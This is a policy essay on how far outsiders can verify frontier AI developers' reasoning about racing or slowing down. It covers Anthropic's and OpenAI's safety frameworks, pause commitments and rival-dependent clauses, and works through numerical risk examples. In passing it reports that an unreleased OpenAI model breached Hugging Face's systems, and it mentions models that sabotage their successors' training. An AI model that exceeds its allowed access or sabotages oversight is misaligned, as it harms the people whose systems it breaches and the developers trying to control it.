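# How far outsiders can check AI developers' reasoning about racing and slowing down

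## What it takes for outsiders to check a developer's reasoning

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Several of their leaders say openly that such models could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or because people lose control of them, yet the companies keep building them. They explain their speed by citing both the danger of the models and the danger of falling behind less careful rivals. A developer's strategic reasoning is its argument for how fast to train and release models, given its rivals and the risks. Governments, customers and the public have a stake in whether that reasoning is sound, but they see very little of it.

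A delay that Anthropic announced in late 2026 shows how hard it is for outsiders to check a developer's claims. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported a statement of 30 November by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually most expensive stage of building a model. The newsletter Tech Trenches argued that nobody outside Anthropic could confirm the delay, because no outsider had seen the original November date, no outsider will see the run begin in January, and Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough. The newsletter's author still believed the company up to a point, but because of the penalty for lying rather than anything he could observe about the training run. Anthropic had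 already mentioned a delay in its prospectus, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

### Facts about a model and reasons for a speed

Outsiders today mostly check claims about models. A developer publishes test results and describes a product's safeguards, and other people can try to reproduce the results or defeat the safeguards. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a team at the UK's AI Safety Institute that tested safeguards in 2024 and showed how easily users could prompt the models of the time into answering requests they would otherwise refuse.

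How fast a company trains depends on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is, how soon it expects dangerous capabilities, how close it thinks its rivals are, and how it expects them to behave if they take the lead. Together, these beliefs are the developer's world model (machine-learning researchers use the phrase for something else). Testing an AI model can't settle these questions. Two companies with identical models and test results could reach opposite decisions because one thinks its nearest rival is reckless and two months behind, while the other thinks its nearest rival is careful and a year behind.

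Developers publish far less about this second matter. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, wrote in March 2026 that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that explained its decisions to proceed in a structured way. Its Risk Reports assess both overall risk and marginal risk, which is roughly the risk its own models add given what competitors are doing. A judgement of marginal risk depends on assumptions about rivals, because one more dangerous model adds little risk if rivals' models are already dangerous. Readers can do little to assess the judgement unless they can see those assumptions, and Williams and Freund caution that the reports still rest largely on self-reporting.

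### The unilateral-slowing argument

One piece of strategic reasoning does more work than any other in discussions of speed. It is the claim that a developer that slows down alone raises the total risk, because less careful rivals take the lead. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a short version when he said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training, in remarks to TIME that Futurism quotes. A longer version stands in the introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, meaning its published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Laid out premise by premise, the argument goes roughly like this:

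1. The risk of catastrophe depends on what all frontier developers do.
2. If one developer slows, its rivals carry on at about their old speed.
3. The developer that slowed is then likely to lose the lead.
4. The rivals who take the lead are less careful, so the risk is higher with them in front.
5. A developer that has dropped back loses its ability to do useful safety research and to influence the others.
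6. The harm described in 3, 4 and 5 is greater than the benefit of the extra care that slowing allows.

Therefore, slowing alone raises total risk. Anthropic does not state premise 6 in that introduction, but the conclusion depends on it. The company's wording is also milder than the conclusion. It says a lone pause "could" make the world less safe and that the situation "has not yet arisen". That may be enough to justify refusing an unconditional promise to pause, but not to justify going fast in any particular month.

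Premise 2 reflects what Anthropic calls a collective action problem, in which every member of a group would be better off if all held back, but any member that holds back alone bears the burden and gets little of the benefit. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described developers in these terms in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to pace development. Pacing means holding the growth of capabilities to a rate that safety work can match, without stopping. The signatories accepted that no company could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". But the unilateral-slowing argument is about harm to everybody else, which is easily confused with the competitive harm to the company that slows. A developer might lose customers, revenue and its best engineers by slowing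 down and still leave the world safer.

When several companies assert premise 4, at most one of them can be right that all its rivals are less careful than it is. The others can still say that some rival is less careful, but then it matters a lot which rival would take the lead.

The fifth premise is a matter of degree, even by Anthropic's account. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that a leading company can influence the rest of the industry to adopt better practices, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". He grants that being ahead also accelerates the field, and adds in a footnote that a company that isn't leading can have some of the same influence. Mowshowitz (2026) responds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company racing for the lead to set an example induces others to race too, and he thinks the example itself falls far short of what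 safety requires. He also complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that the right choices can make the risks very small. That claim matters because the value of keeping a careful developer in the lead depends on how safe that developer is.

### A worked example

Numbers help here, even invented ones. Suppose that only the conduct of whoever leads affects the risk, and that a certain developer is now ahead. If it leads carefully, the risk of catastrophe is 2%. If it leads in haste, the risk is 6%. If a rival leads, the risk is 10%. Haste keeps the developer in front with probability 0.8, so the total risk from haste is

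0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 10% = 6.8%.

Let *p* be the chance that the developer still leads after slowing down. The total risk from slowing is

*p* × 2% + (1 − *p*) × 10% = 10% − 8% × *p*.

This is lower than 6.8% whenever *p* exceeds 0.4, so slowing down could make the world safer even if the developer would be more likely than not to lose the lead.

The threshold of 0.4 moves a long way when one of the other estimates changes:

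| Change to the example | Total risk from haste | Slowing alone is safer if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 0.40 |
| Haste adds little: 3% instead of 6% | 4.4% | 0.70 |
| The rival is nearly as careful: 7% instead of 10% | 6.2% | 0.16 |
| The rival is much worse: 20% instead of 10% | 8.8% | 0.62 |
| Haste keeps the lead only half the time | 8.0% | 0.25 |

In every row, the rival is more dangerous than the hasty developer, and the developer may lose the lead by slowing, so every row fits the argument as companies put it in words. But if *p* is 0.45, slowing is safer in three rows and more dangerous in the other two. Someone who hears only that rivals are less careful and that slowing risks the lead can't tell which row describes the world, and so can't test the claim that slowing alone would backfire.

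The overall level of danger doesn't affect the threshold, which stays at 0.4 if all three risks rise by ten percentage points. An optimist and a pessimist about AI can therefore agree on whether a developer should slow, provided they agree on the differences in risk between careful leadership, hasty leadership and a rival's leadership. The value of *p* also falls as the delay gets longer. A developer half a year ahead risks much less by waiting six weeks than by waiting a year, so anyone who says that slowing would backfire should say how much slowing they mean.

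The followers' conduct may matter too. Suppose the developer uses its slower months to produce safety methods that rivals adopt, which cuts the risk under a rival's lead from 10% to 8%. Slowing is then safer whenever *p* exceeds 0.2. If falling behind instead deprives the world of valuable safety research, as premise 5 claims, and the risk under a rival's lead rises to 12%, the threshold rises to 0.52. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, built spreadsheet models of a two-player race and likewise found that the better speed depends on many parameters within plausible ranges.

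An outsider needs only a rough range for *p* to check the unilateral-slowing argument, and a developer that declines to slow has already acted on some view of *p*, however rough. In the first version of the example, a *p* of 0.15 gives the same result as 0.25, because both are below 0.4. One might still object that nobody has these numbers. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that well-grounded, quantified answers about AI risks may be out of reach until the dangerous systems exist. On his view, early commitments will be thinly justified, and critics do better to ask how often a company revises them and whether it resolves the questions it has left open. Karnofsky, who later led the drafting of Anthropic's present framework, was mainly discussing hazards such as weapons production. His defence is reasonable for those hazards but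 weaker for the unilateral-slowing argument.

### If-then commitments

A developer can also state in advance the circumstances in which it would delay training or release. These are called slowing conditions, and the most common way to write one is as an if-then commitment. The Carnegie Endowment defines this as a promise that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. The level of ability that X describes is a capability threshold.

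In the same paper's example, X is the ability to coach a malicious person to a substantial chance (say, above 10%) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Y requires that determined users reliably fail to get such coaching from the model, and that terrorists be highly unlikely to be able to steal the model's files. Nobody can test X directly, because the subjects would be producing weapons, so testers give the model easier tasks, such as questions about laboratory chemistry. Poor results on an easy task suggest that the model is well short of the threshold. A prudent developer acts when results come near the threshold, without waiting for proof.

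This arrangement is attractive because people can accept it whether they expect the capability next year or never. But the Carnegie Endowment also suggests that early voluntary commitments include an escape clause that would let a developer stop complying if a rival that ignores such rules comes close to building more capable models. With that clause, the commitment would again depend on beliefs about rivals and be open to the unilateral-slowing argument.

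Writing the condition down beforehand also matters. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests conditions that people would have set in 2020, such as apparent deception by a model, and claims that models have since met or nearly met all of them. Readers may doubt the list because it was written with hindsight, and that doubt is hard to resolve because there is no document from 2020 to consult.

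### Five tests

Whether an outsider can check a developer's reasoning about speed comes down to five questions.

1. Does the developer state its premises, with magnitudes? Ranges are good enough.
2. Does the slowing condition refer to something observable? A test result or a date would do. Amodei's remark about building AI safely, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", refers to a belief, and the belief is his own company's.
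3. Can someone outside the company observe it? The start of a training run is a perfectly definite event, but Anthropic's staff are the ones who see it.
4. Does a change of mind leave a dated record with reasons? The Responsible Scaling Policy lists nine dated versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and Anthropic posts short descriptions of the changes on its website. A training schedule that a company never published can change without a trace.
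5. Does anything follow if the statement is false or the developer breaks the promise? The consequence might be a lawsuit, a regulator's order or plain embarrassment. Carnegie Endowment doubts that voluntary commitments will, in the long run, stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. (Racing means going faster, or with less safety work, than a developer would choose if it had no rivals.)

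These five tests don't show whether a developer is right to go fast, but if it passes all of them, other people would be in a position to find a mistake in its reasoning.

### "We will slow if our rivals do"

The tests apply to a promise to slow down if rivals do, which appeals to nearly everyone in a collective action problem. Anthropic made a pledge along these lines in June 2026. Tech Trenches said this pledge "never has to be kept" because at least one rival will always refuse.

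A developer that promises to slow down if its rivals do is assuming that slowing alone is pointless or harmful, but it gives no estimate that would let outsiders judge that assumption. The condition is also unclear. It could depend on which companies count as rivals, and on whether one Chinese laboratory that carries on releases everyone else from slowing. It is also unclear whether a company counts as slowing if it trains smaller models, trains the same models later, or only releases them later. Even if these details were settled, outsiders can see a rival's training schedule no better than they can see the developer's own. If the condition is never met, the developer never has to announce anything, so there will be no dated record to check. And a developer accused of breaking its promise can reply that its rivals had not really slowed.

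The problem is worse when all the developers make the same promise. Suppose A and B each promise to slow down if the other does. Both keep their promises if both slow down or if neither ever does. A breaks its promise only if B slows down and A doesn't. The promise is still useful, because the fear that A won't follow is a reason for B not to slow down. But it can reassure B only if the developers have some way to check on each other, so that B can count on A to notice that B has slowed down and can then see whether A has followed.

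A developer's pledge to slow down if its rivals do would be easier to check if it named the rivals, defined slowing (no new training run above a given size, for instance), appointed an inspector whom all the rivals would let in, and set the number of days the developer has to follow them. Anthropic has written commitments that apply where it "can be confident" that other relevant developers are doing the same. That wording leaves open what evidence would make it confident and who else would get to see that evidence.

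### Who can check what

The third test is whether "someone outside" can observe the condition, and outsiders vary widely in what they can see. The public has only what a developer publishes and what leaks. Evaluators and regulators may see internal material in confidence, but everyone else must then rely on their verdict without seeing the evidence. Investors get the disclosures the law requires, and they have legal remedies if the company misleads them. Anthropic gained many such investors on 19 November 2026, when its shares began trading after an offering that raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Investors' protection covers matters that affect the value of their shares, and they may not ask first about a small chance of a global catastrophe.

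These audiences can check different things. The easiest to check is whether a developer's statements are consistent over time and across audiences, which anyone with patience can do. A reader can compare Amodei's essay with the prospectus, as Tech Trenches did, and find that one describes a delay as a business risk and the other describes it as a safety measure. The two descriptions are compatible. Comparing them reveals something about how the company addresses each audience, but it does not establish when the run was going to start.

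Checking adherence, meaning whether the developer did what it said, requires records such as computing schedules, staff assignments, and logs of which jobs ran and when. An embedded evaluator, an independent assessor with lasting, employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff, could examine these records. Checking adherence would be a modest task for the November delay, provided the original plan exists in a dated document.

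Truth is the hardest to check. An outsider has to establish both whether the developer believes what it says about its rivals and the risks, and whether those beliefs are correct. Internal memos and forecasts could help to show what the developer believes. But an evaluator inside a single company has limited evidence about whether it is right, because the value of *p* depends on how far along the rivals are and what they would do next, and the company itself is partly guessing. A regulator with access to several developers at once would be better placed to estimate *p* than any of them.

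## OpenAI's written conditions about rivals

OpenAI has twice written down how it would respond to a rival. In 2018 it promised to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to building general AI. In 2025, by contrast, it reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a careless rival built or released a dangerous model. Under both rules, OpenAI in practice judges how careful the rival is.

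### The promise to stop and assist

The 2018 promise appears in OpenAI's Charter, a short statement of the company's principles for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI feared that the last stage of development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would settle the details in "case-by-case agreements", but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

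For this one case, OpenAI rejected the conclusion of the unilateral-slowing argument. That argument works only if whoever takes the lead is less careful. In the worked example, suppose instead that the rival would lead as carefully as the developer at its best, with a 2% risk of catastrophe. Haste then carries a total risk of 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 2% = 5.2%, while slowing carries a risk of 2%, however likely the developer is to lose the lead.

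The Charter also gives a reason for stopping that the example leaves out, which is that a leader with no close rivals has time to take precautions. This reason weakens as the number of close rivals grows. By 2025 OpenAI was writing of "a growing number of labs producing frontier AI models", so if it had stepped aside then, the leading project would probably still have had close competitors.

The clause would be hard to apply. OpenAI gave no test for "value-aligned", and for "close" it gave only the illustrative trigger. It didn't say whose estimate of the odds would count, or whether "success" meant building AGI or building it safely. "Stop competing" could mean ending research or only withdrawing a product. Since the promise is OpenAI's own, its leaders would presumably decide whether the trigger had been met. They would need to know how far along the rival was, which the rival has commercial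 reasons to hide. If they put the rival's chances at 45% and the rival's supporters said 55%, nobody could show who was right.

A developer that accepts the unilateral-slowing argument is also unlikely to find a safety-conscious project that the clause would have it assist, because it justifies its own speed by the belief that its important rivals are less careful than it is. Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any effect on how AGI turns out. This is consistent with the promise to assist, since a developer could keep up until somebody careful is about to win. But it would have a reason to go fast every year, and the promise could give it a reason to stop only once.

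### The world model of 2023

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI set out more of the beliefs behind its speed. Four of them matter most here:

- The benefits of AGI are so great that stopping its development forever is neither possible nor desirable.
- A gradual transition is safer than a sudden one, so it is better to release a series of increasingly powerful models and learn from each.
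- Safety research and capability research often have to advance together, because OpenAI's best safety work came from its most capable models.
- An AGI that can speed up its own development might bring about major changes very quickly, and a slower takeoff is easier to make safe.

The first three beliefs favour building and releasing, and the last favours slowing down near the end. How a company should trade them off depends on estimates that the essay doesn't give, including the probability of catastrophe, the date of AGI and how far ahead or behind any rival was. OpenAI said it would operate as if the risks were existential, but a company could say that whether it put the risk at 1% or 30%.

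The essay barely mentions rivals, and where it does, it treats them as a reason for caution. OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms its own releases might cause. It said it would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if such harms came to outweigh the benefits. This is loosely a condition for slowing down, but outsiders could not tell from any test result or event that the balance had shifted. OpenAI also thought developers would probably need to coordinate "to slow down at critical junctures", but it didn't say what would count as one.

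The essay was more definite about outside checks. OpenAI wrote that efforts like its own should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. It added that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training as well, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit growth in the computing power they use to create new models. It also wanted public standards for when to stop a training run, and for major governments to have insight into runs above a certain scale.

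OpenAI acted on some of this. In December 2023 it published the first version of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*.

 

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to "halt further development" of a model at the highest danger level until it has specified adequate safeguards. This standard for stopping is public, though OpenAI wrote it for itself.

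OpenAI weakened the idea of independent audits. In its 2025 framework, it promises outside testing only if it decides that a release warrants it and if such testing is available. On review before training, OpenAI's post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) recommends structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) continues. But two months later, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company named an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board as the reviewers, an arrangement that falls short of independent review.

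A shared limit on computing power remained only a proposal. In late November 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, were still proposing common limits, but now based on what models can do, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

The essay also presented OpenAI's corporate structure as a protection, because shareholders' returns were capped and a nonprofit could override the interests of the business. OpenAI has since restructured into a for-profit company. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the company dropped the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured. Some nonprofit oversight survives, since the board committee just mentioned belongs to the foundation.

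### What became of the Charter's promise

In 2023, OpenAI cited the stop-and-assist clause as evidence of its good incentives. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, listed five principles for the company's work and left the clause out. In the passage closest to it, he expects periods when OpenAI will have to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". Such a pause could help a rival, but Altman doesn't promise to stop competing with anyone.

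The formal status of OpenAI's promise to step aside is unclear. Euronews (2026) reported the change as the end of the promise, but the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 with the promise intact. In the same month, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the five new principles. An outsider could read both documents and not know which one bound the company.

OpenAI may have dropped the clause because its view of how AGI will be developed has changed. The Charter envisions a single project reaching AGI first, and helping that project makes sense if it is careful. Altman now argues that a handful of companies should not hold power over superintelligence, and Euronews quotes him as wanting "for no one to have the ring". Someone who believes this has a reason not to commit OpenAI to helping one leading project. That is a respectable reason for dropping the clause, but Altman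 doesn't give it in *Our principles*, where he promises to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change".

### Permission to relax safeguards

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds. A model at the High level could significantly amplify existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical level could create unprecedented routes to such harm. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and it must also have them during development of a Critical model.

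The adjustment clause covers the case in which another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, on these terms:

1. It has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
2. It judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
3. It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
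4. It keeps its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to back up that claim.

OpenAI's announcement of the new version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the clause more narrowly than the framework itself does. In the announcement, the clause applies when a rival "releases" a high-risk system, while the framework says "develop or release". Anyone can try out a released model, but a model still inside a rival's laboratory is hard even for OpenAI to examine. If the company takes "rigorously confirm" seriously, it could rarely use the clause in response to an unreleased model.

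OpenAI's reason for the clause is that a careless rival raises the baseline risk and limits how much good OpenAI's own safeguards can do. This is plausible for misuse. A terrorist whom OpenAI's model refuses can turn to the rival's model, so the refusal prevents less harm. The reason is much less plausible for a model that causes harm by acting against its developer's wishes, because the danger from the rival's model doesn't reduce the danger from OpenAI's. If each model has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is almost 4%. The framework has separate safeguards for malicious users and misaligned models, but the adjustment clause doesn't distinguish between the two.

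Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the company having to announce an adjustment. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards on an ordinary release are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models and any public evidence of their safeguards. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it may redact or summarise it.

OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes the decision. The leadership appoints the advisory group's members and can decide without the group, though the board's Safety and Security Committee can review the leadership's decisions and the board may reverse them. It is also unclear who would confirm what a rival had done. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but the company says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI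 preparedness team*).

### The version in force

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. In August 2026 the company had early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity, and another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI wrote the same day, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would "evolve" the framework and needed an approach that went beyond it.

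Two weeks later, OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release under the existing framework. The post linked to the April 2025 version, so OpenAI had reached the Critical level without first making the update it had expected to make. Readers had to learn what OpenAI required of a Critical model from blog posts, one of which also announced that Astra had passed. At the end of September, OpenAI was "working on a framework to codify these practices". The April 2025 version, including its adjustment clause, appears to have remained the latest into late November.

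OpenAI did not rely on the clause to release Astra. Its published argument was about Astra's own safeguards and cited no rival.

### The two clauses under the five tests

| Test | Stop-and-assist clause (2018) | Adjustment clause (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Premises with magnitudes | One probability and one period, as an example | None |
| Observable condition | No; the rival's values and odds of success are matters of judgement | In part; a release is an event, but "comparable" safeguards are a matter of judgement |
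| Visible from outside | No | In part for a released model, hardly at all for one in development |
| Dated record of changes, with reasons | No; the 2026 principles omit the clause without explanation | A public notice if OpenAI invokes the clause, but no promise to give full reasons |
| Consequence of a breach | Embarrassment | Embarrassment, or reversal by OpenAI's board |

Outsiders can check the adjustment clause more easily, mainly because OpenAI has to tell the public when it uses the clause. But they can only judge a reduction in safeguards if they know the earlier level, and OpenAI's standard gives no figure, only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post from 2025, concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

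Published measurements could provide the missing baseline. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to extract forbidden help with cyberattacks, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. If a later model with similar abilities refused 70% on the same tests, outsiders would have reason to ask whether OpenAI had adjusted its requirements. They would still depend on OpenAI to run the tests and report the results.

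### Should a developer have such a clause?

One argument for the clause is that a company that would lower its safeguards under competitive pressure should admit this beforehand and accept some limits on how it does so. If it instead makes a stronger-sounding unconditional promise and then abandons it under pressure, the public gets no warning and the company has accepted no limits. The clause also protects a careful developer from losing customers to a careless one for no gain in safety. Altman and Brockman made a related argument in November 2026, when they said common standards would keep developers that prioritise safety from being at a disadvantage. Under the Charter, OpenAI had been willing to stop competing altogether.

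The main argument against such a clause is that if every developer has one, each can cite the others to justify weakening its own safeguards. OpenAI anticipated this, and its requirement to stay more protective than the rival is meant to prevent "a race to the bottom on safety". The requirement would work if everyone measured safeguards on the same scale. Suppose developer A scores 80 and developer B scores 60. A may cite B and come down to 61, but B can't then cite A to go lower, because A is still more protective, so the decline stops.

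However, no such scale exists. Developer A might be strong at preventing misuse and weak at preventing theft of its model, while developer B is the reverse. If each thinks the risk it handles better matters more, each sincerely regards itself as the more protective. Each can then repeatedly cite the other, relax its safeguards a little, and still consider itself the more protective.

OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not "meaningfully" increase is a further limit, but it applies to one adjustment by one company. If ten developers each make a change that adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and each considers that too little to matter, together they add two points, even though each could have followed its own rule. Someone would have to add up the changes across companies to notice the total, and OpenAI's framework doesn't assign anyone to do this.

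## Why Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause

OpenAI's adjustment clause lets the company lower its safeguards when a rival is careless. In 2023 Anthropic made a stronger promise, to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, with an exception for reckless rivals in the small print. It withdrew the promise in February 2026 and published its reasons.

### The promise and its exception

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 19 September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for the relevant level (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). The commitment as worded did not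 depend on what rivals did, and "and/or" left open whether Anthropic would stop training or only delay a release.

Anthropic promoted its commitment to pause. In its 2023 statement *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company called that commitment perhaps the most notable part of a policy it was adopting "unilaterally". As late as March 2025, Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment" to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until measures were in place to keep the risk acceptable.

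Anthropic's commitment to pause at first had a narrow exception. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate. The promise to pause therefore formally depended on what rivals did some months before OpenAI wrote its adjustment clause, but Anthropic would have started from its full safeguards and had to explain any reduction in them.

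### The level that Anthropic never defined

A promise to pause until the right safeguards exist means little if nobody has said what the right safeguards are. Anthropic recognized this problem in 2023 and compared its method to "building the airplane while flying it". It defined ASL-2 for its existing models and ASL-3 for the next level of risk, and it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when the company would stop. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, replied that the company had committed to write further halting conditions by the time it reached ASL-3.

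Anthropic withdrew the promise on 31 March 2025, in version 2.1, and activated its ASL-3 safeguards that May. A dispute followed over whether it had revised a commitment or broken one. Anthropic explained in the policy's changelog that capability thresholds don't naturally fall into discrete levels, so defining each level in advance would add needless complexity. Instead, it would reconsider the whole list of thresholds at each upgrade. Anthropic has a good defence under the letter of the policy, because it cancelled the promise before activating ASL-3 and left a dated record. But anyone who had trusted the policy because of that promise lost the benefit of it shortly before it would have mattered.

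On 14 May 2025 Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the danger from weapons at this level came mainly from many users bypassing the safeguards. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic changed its requirements "somewhat when inconvenient". Outsiders can't easily judge that complaint, because a change can be both convenient and justified, but they can see what changed and when because Anthropic kept the old wording on its website.

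### Anthropic's case for version 3.0

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic opened it with the unilateral-slowing argument and a comparison with the old policy, in which it had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Anthropic now held that the combined risk from all developers is what matters to society.

In an announcement the same day, Anthropic said it had hoped the old policy would force its own staff to build better safeguards and lead rivals to copy it, and that both had happened to some degree. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and a model's answers for dangerous content. Within months of the first RSP, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks.

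Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. This failed partly because nobody could say for certain whether a model had crossed one. In biology, Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but these results don't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends. Meanwhile, political priorities had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and discussions of safety had made little progress in the US federal government.

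The company added that it might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which grades the security of AI models from 1 to 5. Level 5 is meant to stop the most capable state attackers, and RAND considers it "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to be sure of complying, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

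Ambiguous tests are a weak reason to drop the promise, because Anthropic could instead write better thresholds or act early, as it did when it activated the ASL-3 safeguards without proof that a model needed them. The need for safeguards that no company can build alone is a better reason, because a pause until they exist could last for years. But a pause that long makes the world more dangerous only if rivals carry on and do worse, so this reason also depends on the argument against slowing down unilaterally.

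### What Anthropic will do alone

The main change in version 3.0 is a split between measures that Anthropic promises whatever its rivals do and measures that it recommends for every frontier developer. Anthropic arranges them by capability threshold:

| What a model can do | What Anthropic will do alone | What it recommends for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
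| Help expert teams to make new weapons far more destructive than COVID-19 | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses; advise policymakers on early detection | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's Level 4 |
| Sabotage important work, such as the training of its successors | Report on capabilities, monitoring and the level of risk | A strong argument that models won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely |
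| Automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as AI | Ambitious security projects, central logs of AI development, tests of the models' behaviour, and reports with outside review | A strong argument covering attackers backed by leading states, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and the models' own goals |

The difference is largest in the last row, where Anthropic promises to carry out activities but recommends that developers demonstrate a result. Anthropic could complete every activity and still be unable to show that its models were safe. Under the old policy, it was supposed to pause if it couldn't show this.

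Williams and Freund say that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards for future models and might lower them if rivals didn't match them, but now starts with weaker ones and will add to them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Under the old policy, Anthropic also promised an "affirmative case" for safety once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Version 3.0 drops that threshold and has only a much higher one for AI research. Williams and Freund add that it's unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to deliver the measures it has promised to take on its own.

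### Where a duty to delay survives

In an appendix about competitors, Anthropic kept two circumstances in which it will delay development and deployment:

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has a "highly capable" model, or will have one imminently, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
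- **Its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then match or exceed their safeguards and delay until it can.

If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

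Both circumstances fit the unilateral-slowing argument. A developer with a long lead can slow down without losing it, and falling behind does little harm if the developer's rivals are careful. But the two circumstances leave out many cases in between where slowing is still safer. In the worked example, slowing is safer whenever the developer's chance of keeping the lead, *p*, exceeds 0.4. At *p* = 0.6, the total risk is 5.2% from slowing, compared with 6.8% from haste. A developer with a 40% chance of losing the lead can hardly have clear evidence that no competitor is close, so Anthropic's appendix wouldn't require it to delay.

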